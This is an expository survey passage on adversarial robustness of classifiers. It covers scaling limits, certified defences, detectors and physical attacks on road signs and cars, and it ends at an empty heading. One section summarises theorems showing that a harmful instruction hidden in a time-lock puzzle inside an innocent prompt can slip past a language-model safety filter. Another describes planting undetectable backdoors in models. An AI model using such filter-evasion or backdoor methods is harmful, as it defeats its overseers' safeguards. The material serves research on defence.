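In the April 2026 listing, the top CIFAR-10 entry at ε = 8/255 was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). An attacker with full knowledge of the network can still fool it on more than a quarter of the test images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported higher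 robust accuracy for a vision transformer that isn't on the list. CIFAR-100, which has similar images but 100 classes, is much harder.

| Images | Classifier | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Top entry on RobustBench | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | 95.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | Top entry on RobustBench | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wu and colleagues | 44.07% | 82.45% |

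Progress has slowed. The best CIFAR-10 score rose by about 22 points between 2017 and October 2020, and by about 8 points from then to the 2024 entry.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would close the rest of the gap. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images, which came from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For images of perfect quality it is:

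loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. The fit put the limit at about 90% robust accuracy. Getting close to it would take around 10³⁰ operations, or an estimated 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips of the time. That is up to a billion times as much computation as the study's best network used, so the prediction rests on a very long extrapolation.

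The researchers also looked for a reason why accuracy should stop at 90%. Three of them and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images, or 7% of the whole test set, no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Others showed nothing recognizable. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

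If people got every other test image right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three people knew the purpose of the study and they also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images wrong, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people, so 90.46% isn't a human robust accuracy. The study does show that at this budget it is no longer safe to assume that an attacked image keeps its original label, and that more than a quarter of the errors counted against the best network are doubtful.

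### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks. For the 41 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 that had an ordinary counterpart with exactly the same architecture, clean accuracy was 7.92 percentage points lower on average, and the smallest gap was 2.18 points. The average gap was 13.96 points for ten such networks on CIFAR-100, and 8.52 points for 30 on ImageNet at ε = 4/255.

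Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some conflict of this kind can be unavoidable, and proved it for a toy problem. The label y is 1 or −1. The first input equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each other input is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With 10,000 of these inputs and η = 0.03, each one alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

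An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak input so that its mean becomes −ηy. She can't change the sign of the first input, which would take a change of more than 1. After her attack, an input from class 1 whose first value is correct looks exactly like an ordinary input from class −1 whose first value is wrong. No classifier can get both right. The attacked inputs of this kind are 19 times as common as the ordinary ones they resemble, which leads to the limit:

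robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × error rate on ordinary inputs

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the first input, which is the robust one, gets 95% for both clean and robust accuracy. No amount of data or computing power would help, because the robust input indicates the wrong class 5% of the time.

Human vision suggests that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict on photographs. In 2020, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are farther apart than twice the usual perturbation budget. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on these images, although this doesn't show that training can find one that also works on new images.

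Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that much of the clean accuracy lost in robust training is due to too little data and training. A vision transformer trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Training on a mixture with 90% artificial images raised these to 94.40% and 73.77%. A larger network and longer training raised both again. If the conflict in the toy problem explained most of the gap, gains in robust accuracy at this level should have lowered clean accuracy.

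Improvement is harder to find when the network and training set are fixed. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares training methods on the same small network. On CIFAR-10, a method from 2020 reached 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, while one from 2023 reached 81.90% and 49.40%. The later method gained some clean accuracy but lost a similar amount of robust accuracy.

Combining networks is another way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Two entries on RobustBench mix the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. One has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%, and the other has 95.23% and 68.06%. Both clean accuracies are slightly above the 94.78% of the ordinary network on the list. That comparison favors the combined classifiers, however, because they use larger networks and more data, and the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches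 99.50%.

Part of the conflict comes from the test. Some attacked images look to people like another class, and a classifier can score well on them only by ignoring differences that people use to tell the two classes apart.

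## Proofs of robustness and the detection of attacks

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so some researchers look for proofs instead. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's answer on a given input, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

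### Bounding the effect of a perturbation

For a linear classifier, a certificate takes one line of arithmetic. In the three-pixel example from the start, class A leads class B by 3x₁ − 5x₂, which is 0.50 for the original image. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can reduce this lead by at most 3ε + 5ε = 8ε, so the label cannot change if ε is below 0.0625.

Finding the exact limit for a neural network is NP-hard. Exact methods can determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, but they only work on networks of moderate size. Conservative methods are faster. They either prove that an input is safe or are inconclusive, and they are sometimes inconclusive for safe inputs.

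Interval bound propagation, a common conservative method, computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time. In the three-pixel example with ε = 0.05, score A must lie between 2.05 and 2.75, and score B between 1.65 and 2.15. These ranges overlap, so the method cannot certify the prediction, although the exact calculation shows that A leads by at least 0.10. No single image can produce both the lowest A and the highest B, because the first requires a darker first pixel and the second a brighter one. In a deep network, the bounds become looser with each layer.

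Researchers therefore train networks to be easy to certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combined adversarial training with a penalty based on interval bounds. They started from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. For that network, a verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The new network, with the same architecture, had 35.84% certified accuracy and 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the proofs covered almost all the images that withstood the attack. However, the training lowered clean accuracy by almost 20 percentage points.

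Another approach limits how fast a network's output can change. If moving the input by a distance d changes a score by at most K·d, and the sign of the score decides the label, the label cannot change within a distance of |score|/K. In the three-pixel example, the lead of 0.50 changes by at most √(3² + 5²) = 5.83 per unit of L2 distance, so the guaranteed radius is 0.50/5.83 = 0.086. Multiplying the limits of all the layers in a deep network gives a valid K, but it is usually far too large to be useful. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, kept this bound tight by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. Their largest ImageNet network has two billion weights.

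### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a stronger guarantee for it. The method turns any base classifier into a new one. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If p is more than one half, the new classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 norm below:

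R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean, as in the sphere theorem. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the safe radius is 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. The defender knows only that 99% of the original cloud gets label A, so the proof has to allow for the worst arrangement of the other 1%, in which all of it lies on the side the attacker is moving towards, behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. The cloud has a standard deviation of 0.5 in that direction, so a boundary that cuts off 1% lies 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16 from the centre. If the attacker moves the cloud by 1, the centre is still 0.16 short of the boundary and A wins with 63% of the votes, while a move of 1.16 produces a tie.

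The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to classifiers of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the lower bound is not above one half, the method abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the guessed label, the lower bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the same formula, with 10,000 copies.

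Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100 of them, though the classifier then abstained on 12% of photographs. An attacker can make the classifier abstain with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius, which brings the vote close to a tie.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

Smoothing works only if the base classifier can recognise very noisy images. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of half the brightness range, while a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.16, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, changes each value by less than 1/255 of that range. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the picture. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ =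 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

The table compares smoothing with newer certificates that use no random sampling. Melis and colleagues include SortNet, an older network with a specialised architecture, in their comparison.

| Classifier | Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
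| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% |

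At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is little more than half the 73.71% that the top network on RobustBench keeps under attack. Progress may also be slower than individual papers suggest. In *CTBench*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retested certified training methods under equal conditions and found that much of the claimed advantage of recent methods disappeared once the older ones were properly tuned.

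At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing in 2019 did better than the two-billion-weight network of 2026. Hu and colleagues object that each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. They also object that certificates take so much computation that most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer. For most uses, though, an error rate of 0.1% seems a smaller worry than attacks outside the certificate's norm.

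Later work has made smoothing more accurate and faster. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a now common design in which a diffusion model (a type of image generator) removes the noise and an ordinary pretrained classifier labels the result. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports better certified accuracy than earlier diffusion-based methods, especially at large radii. Its method takes 53 seconds per ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and is almost ten times faster than standard smoothing. A method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) runs 9 to 12 times faster than the best diffusion-based methods but certifies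 fewer ImageNet images.

The highest recent figures are hard to compare with the rest. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, and clean accuracy of up to 72.3%. It also reports 5.42% certified accuracy at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25. To certify that radius, which is 8σ, the standard formula would require about 10¹⁶ noisy copies, all classified the same way, so the figures must depend on a different calculation.

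### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. A classifier that calls every picture a cat has a certificate of unlimited radius for all of them. If a smoothed classifier mistakes a wolf for a dog and 99% of the noisy copies agree, the mistake gets the same radius of 1.16 as a correct answer would. Researchers can exclude such mistakes from certified accuracy because they know the labels of their test images, but someone using the classifier on new images has no labels to check the answers against.

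The guarantee also covers only changes within a set distance, measured in the chosen norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to 5 brightness levels per value, but not every change within the usual L∞ budget of 8. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel normally exceeds all of these budgets. If the attacker can submit any input, a certificate for it shows only that similar inputs get the same label, so even a fake face built from scratch can have one.

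### Detectors and attackers who know about them

A detector is a separate classifier, or an extra output of the original one, that flags attacked inputs so the system can reject them. Detecting these inputs seems easier than classifying them correctly, because a detector only has to determine whether something is wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Some used a second neural network, while others looked for unusual statistics in the image or in the classifier's hidden layers, or checked whether the label stayed the same after blurring or random changes.

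Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know one was present. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as MNIST digits.

One of the detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, added an eleventh class for adversarial examples to an MNIST classifier. It caught 98.5% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner had made for the original classifier. They then ran the same attack on the eleven-class network, with one of the ten digits as the target class. The attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

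When the detector is a separate network, the attacker has to fool two models at once. Carlini and Wagner did this by joining them into one. If the detector's output D(x) is positive for a suspicious input, they define the score of an eleventh class as:

(D(x) + 1) × the classifier's highest score for x

As long as the highest score is positive, the eleventh class wins exactly when the detector flags the input. An attack that makes the joined network choose an ordinary class therefore also evades the detector. Such attacks succeeded every time on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, even against an attacker unaware of the detector, catching 70% of the attacks meant also flagging 40% of ordinary images.

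These detectors had learned the traits of particular attacks, which Carlini and Wagner showed are not traits that every adversarial example must have.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

The failure of ten detectors doesn't prove that an eleventh would fail. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε for an image x. This means that it accepts x and labels it correctly, and that for every altered image within ε of x it either gives the correct label or refuses to answer. Unlimited computation would turn this detector into a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2:

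1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts.
3. Return the detector's label for that image, or a random label if there is none.

An attacker who moves x by at most ε/2 cannot defeat this procedure. The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the altered image. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

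Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector refuses an input if the classifier labels any image within ε/2 of it differently, but its clean accuracy may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy. In practice, a detector can approximate this rule by refusing every input for which the classifier has no robustness certificate.

The option to refuse inputs therefore at most doubles the perturbation budget a classifier can withstand. Tramèr used this result to check published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with at least 90% at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, though their developers had not claimed such a breakthrough. Later attacks completely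 broke many of these detectors.

Step 2 is impractical for neural networks because no known method can reliably search everything within ε/2 of a photograph for an image that the network accepts. The reduction therefore doesn't rule out a fast detector for a task that has no fast robust classifier. Limits that hold even with unlimited computation, such as the conflict between accuracy and robustness in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, also apply to detectors, but proofs that robust classification takes too much computation do not.

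Tramèr replies that the implied classifier would be surprising however slow it was, because the reduction needs no extra training data and the evidence in 2021 suggested that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does. The reduction is therefore a reason to doubt extraordinary claims for a detector, but it does not disprove them.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied the same question for attackers and defenders with limited resources. They compared detection with mitigation, in which the defender gives a correct answer without having to recognise the attack. They proved that the two are equivalent for classification but can differ for tasks that allow many correct answers, such as writing text. The paper constructs a task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not,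 assuming that three advanced cryptographic tools exist, including a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), the rewritten version of their paper, proves that computation spent after seeing an input can protect better than any fixed model published in advance. The proof again covers a specially constructed task and relies on cryptographic assumptions, so it gives little reason to expect the same for photographs. There, Yuan and colleagues found that letting commercial models reason first made almost no difference.

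### Weaknesses that no efficient test can find

Cryptography can also hide a weakness inside a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a weakness and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any applicant how to get approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

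The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works for any model and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The altered classifier checks whether part of the input forms a valid signature, and changes its answer if so. No efficient method that only queries the model can find even one input on which it differs from the original. Someone who inspects the model's code might still notice the signature check.

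The second construction withstands full inspection of the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, a limitation noted by Quanta Magazine (2023). One of them is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. The proof also assumes that certain problems are hard to solve, such as finding a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a large random graph.

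Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable planted weaknesses a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. If someone can plant such a weakness in a method that trains perfectly robust classifiers, there is a classifier that no efficient test can tell apart from a robust one, even though every input to it has an adversarial example. The argument doesn't undermine a certificate that anyone can check quickly, because the check would fail on the planted classifier and so distinguish it from the robust one. It does apply when a buyer infers robustness from the training method or from tests.

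The client can also try to disable a weakness without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding noise to the inputs, much as in randomised smoothing. This works if the client knows how large the secret changes are, but a company that expects the noise can plan for larger changes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) studies further ways to remove planted weaknesses without detecting them.

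### Filters for language models

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, applied similar tools to filters that block harmful requests to a language model. Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open. The attacker puts a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't open it, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

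Two more theorems cover slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the other, the model has a public key, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption is secure. Ball and colleagues also proved a limit on filters that check the model's answers. This limit holds even for filters with more computing power than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Filters that rewrite prompts can also fail if a hidden watermark could survive the same rewriting.

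All of these theorems show that there are models for which no filter of the stated kind works, but not that a particular model, such as a chatbot already in use, is one of them. Ball and colleagues build the model in their proof to search for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions in them, and they acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. Even the theorem on answers, which starts with an arbitrary model, involves replacing that model with another and choosing a standard of harm to match. Extending the main theorem to a real chatbot would require showing that the chatbot can decode such prompts and acts on them.

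The theorems rule out a guarantee that a filter much weaker than the model behind it will work for every model, so evidence for a filter has to include evidence about the model. The main theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that the owner of such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, but would still have to establish that the filter is trustworthy.

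## Attacks on physical objects and systems in use

Most of the attacks described so far let the attacker choose every number that reaches the classifier. Outside a laboratory, she rarely has that much control. She can put a sticker on a road sign, but the numbers a car's classifier receives also depend on the light, the lens and the position of the car. If she edits a malicious program, it must still run afterward. She may also never find out what the classifier decided.

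### Perturbations that survive a camera

In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio photographed printed adversarial images with a phone, and the photographs still fooled a classifier. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, credits them with the first demonstration in the physical world. But they held the phone almost straight in front of the page and used software to crop and straighten each photograph. Such images usually stopped fooling classifiers when photographed from other angles and distances. If a perturbation brightens one printed dot and darkens its neighbour, a distant camera merges the two and records almost no change. Turning the page moves each change to a different input value, where it may help the classifier identify the image correctly. Printers also get colours slightly wrong.

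Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the changes of view in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered input x′ that solves:

maximise E[log p(target | t(x′))] − λ·E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change of lighting, and E is the average over many of them. The distance d measures how different the altered and original versions look after the transformation, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises that difference. At each step, the attacker draws a new batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results. Averaging tends to cancel out changes that work from only one angle and reinforce those that work from most angles.

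For a solid object, x is the coloured pattern on its surface, and t produces a picture of the object from a random position. Once the position is fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of values in the pattern, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and the printer's colour errors when they planned to print the object.

Researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed so that an ImageNet classifier would label it a rifle, and a baseball designed to be labelled an espresso. In 100 photographs of the turtle from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and was right twice. It labelled the baseball an espresso 59 times, gave another wrong label 31 times and was right 10 times. It had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. In simulation, 200 patterns on ten shapes produced the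 target label in 83.4% of views on average.

Athalye and colleagues found that fooling a classifier across a wider range of transformations, such as changes in viewpoint, generally requires a larger perturbation, and some of their altered objects look odd. The researchers also had full access to the classifier.

### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked real stop signs. They restricted the changes to the sign because an attacker can't control what is behind it. To find where the classifier was most sensitive, they first let the search alter the sign's whole surface, with an L1 penalty that concentrates the changes in a few places. They then repeated the search with changes allowed only in those places, in shapes that looked like graffiti or abstract art, and penalised colours that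 a printer can't reproduce. The search averaged over real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, and over simulated variations.

Black and white stickers in the abstract style made a classifier trained on US signs label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 test photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away. Stickers that imitated graffiti worked in 10 of the 15. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour with a phone mounted on the car and classified every tenth video frame. The abstract stickers produced the target label in 84.8% of these frames. Similar stickers succeeded against another classifier, trained mostly on German signs, in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

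These rates became well known, but the tests were easier for the attacker than a real road would be. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and knew their weights. Some misclassifications were by a small margin; in one photograph, the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%. The researchers also cropped each image by hand so that the sign was in the expected place. When they cropped at random, one classifier gave the target label only 70% of the time and the other 60%, although both still gave a wrong label at least 90% of the time.

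A car also needs a detector, which locates signs in a whole scene as well as identifying them. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that when Lu and colleagues tested the stickers on the best detectors of the time, the stickers failed to fool them. Eykholt and colleagues responded with an improved version that fooled a detector.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial recognition system in real driving, and describes this as the first such success. It was unclear whether the result would hold for other cars until Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, published at the NDSS security conference in 2025).

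They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Since they could not inspect the cars' software, they designed the stickers against two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They drove each car toward the sign at 5 miles per hour in a rooftop car park, three times for each combination of sign, attack and detector. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

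Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars keep detected signs in memory. To check, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign, whereas ordinary tracking software keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

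With such a memory, a sticker has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could recognise it. If it does so with a probability of 0.9 at each of ten independent moments, the car misses the sign only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. The car only has to accept a fake sign once, so a fake with a probability of 0.1 at each moment succeeds 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time. Successive video frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to allow for memory, the reported success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

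Memory can't be the whole explanation for the failures, however, as a breakdown by car shows.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Remembered the sign for a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The only car that missed a sign had a memory, even though the car without a memory resisted every attack. For C1, at least, the more likely explanation is that the stickers did not transfer to the car's own model.

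The low average also gives owners of C2 little reassurance. One of the two successful attacks was the 2017 sticker method, which had transferred between research models only 18.9% of the time but hid the stop sign from this car in all three runs. An attacker who can buy or rent the same kind of car can try several designs and keep one that works.

### Stripes, lights and other sensors

Some attacks on vehicles require no knowledge of the model. In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) described an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing pictures from two lenses. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one:

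distance = focal length × gap between lenses / shift

If a stereo camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and its two lenses are 12 centimetres apart, an object 12 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour, measure a shift of 15 pixels and calculate that the object is 8 metres away.

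Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This made an autonomous vehicle's perception system place part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, in traditional algorithms and in AI models, so machine learning is not the cause. Fences and other regular patterns can also cause the error by accident. The team's defence for traditional algorithms recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing a wrong match. The researchers also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

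*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys threats to a vehicle's whole vision system, from its sensors to its models. In *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, the security writer Denis Laskov (2026) highlights two of the survey's examples, a flashlight that turns a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign and a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer. Other researchers have jammed cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) or sent them false signals. A more robust classifier would not prevent an attacker from blinding a camera, because that attack does not exploit anything the classifier has learned.

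### Classifiers with real opponents

Few people have an obvious reason to put adversarial stickers on a stop sign, but spammers, phishers and malware writers have tried to evade classifiers since the early spam filters. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of how these attackers do it. Because the team included employees of Meta and Norton, it had access to systems that outsiders seldom see.

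Facebook's spam defences have several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale activity, such as an account that sends thousands of test posts. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few posts reach. Spammers get no immediate feedback and can't tell which layer caught a post. An attack that needs many queries to one classifier is therefore poorly suited to this system.

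The team also examined phishing pages from a security company whose detector compares screenshots with the websites of known brands. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Apruzzese and colleagues found that most of them looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the phishers had used old tricks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion, lists these as blurring, cropping and misspelling. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, contained no case that the team could trace to adversarial examples or gradients.

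The choice of pages makes this weaker evidence than it seems. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that a detector of this kind blocks pages that closely imitate a known brand, passes those with little resemblance, and sends those in between to human analysts. A strong gradient attack would push a page well into the range that the detector passes, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files, so the analysts would never see it. The uncertain pages are mostly clumsy or half-successful attempts at evasion.

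A phisher also has to deceive a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had got past such a detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but others were easy to recognise. Victims often make the same mistake as the detector, so calling such a page an adversarial example relies on a trained analyst's judgement.

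Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found similar methods in a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They ran seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Many of the pages had no logo, a logo in a different colour, or no login form. One displayed "FACEBOOK" in capitals where the real site uses small letters. The detectors came from published research, so the phishers were probably not targeting them, but the pages show that simple changes may be enough to make a detector fail. In separate tests, computed perturbations also defeated detectors that rely on logos, and transferred between them.

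Evading a detector takes expertise more than computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the quicker method, yet none of the research papers Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed counted human effort among the resources an attack requires.

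Network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, are even harder to probe. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) judges gradient attacks on them impractical because outsiders cannot see the model or query it freely, and because the features of traffic constrain each other. It considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model a more practical threat.

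### What practitioners expect

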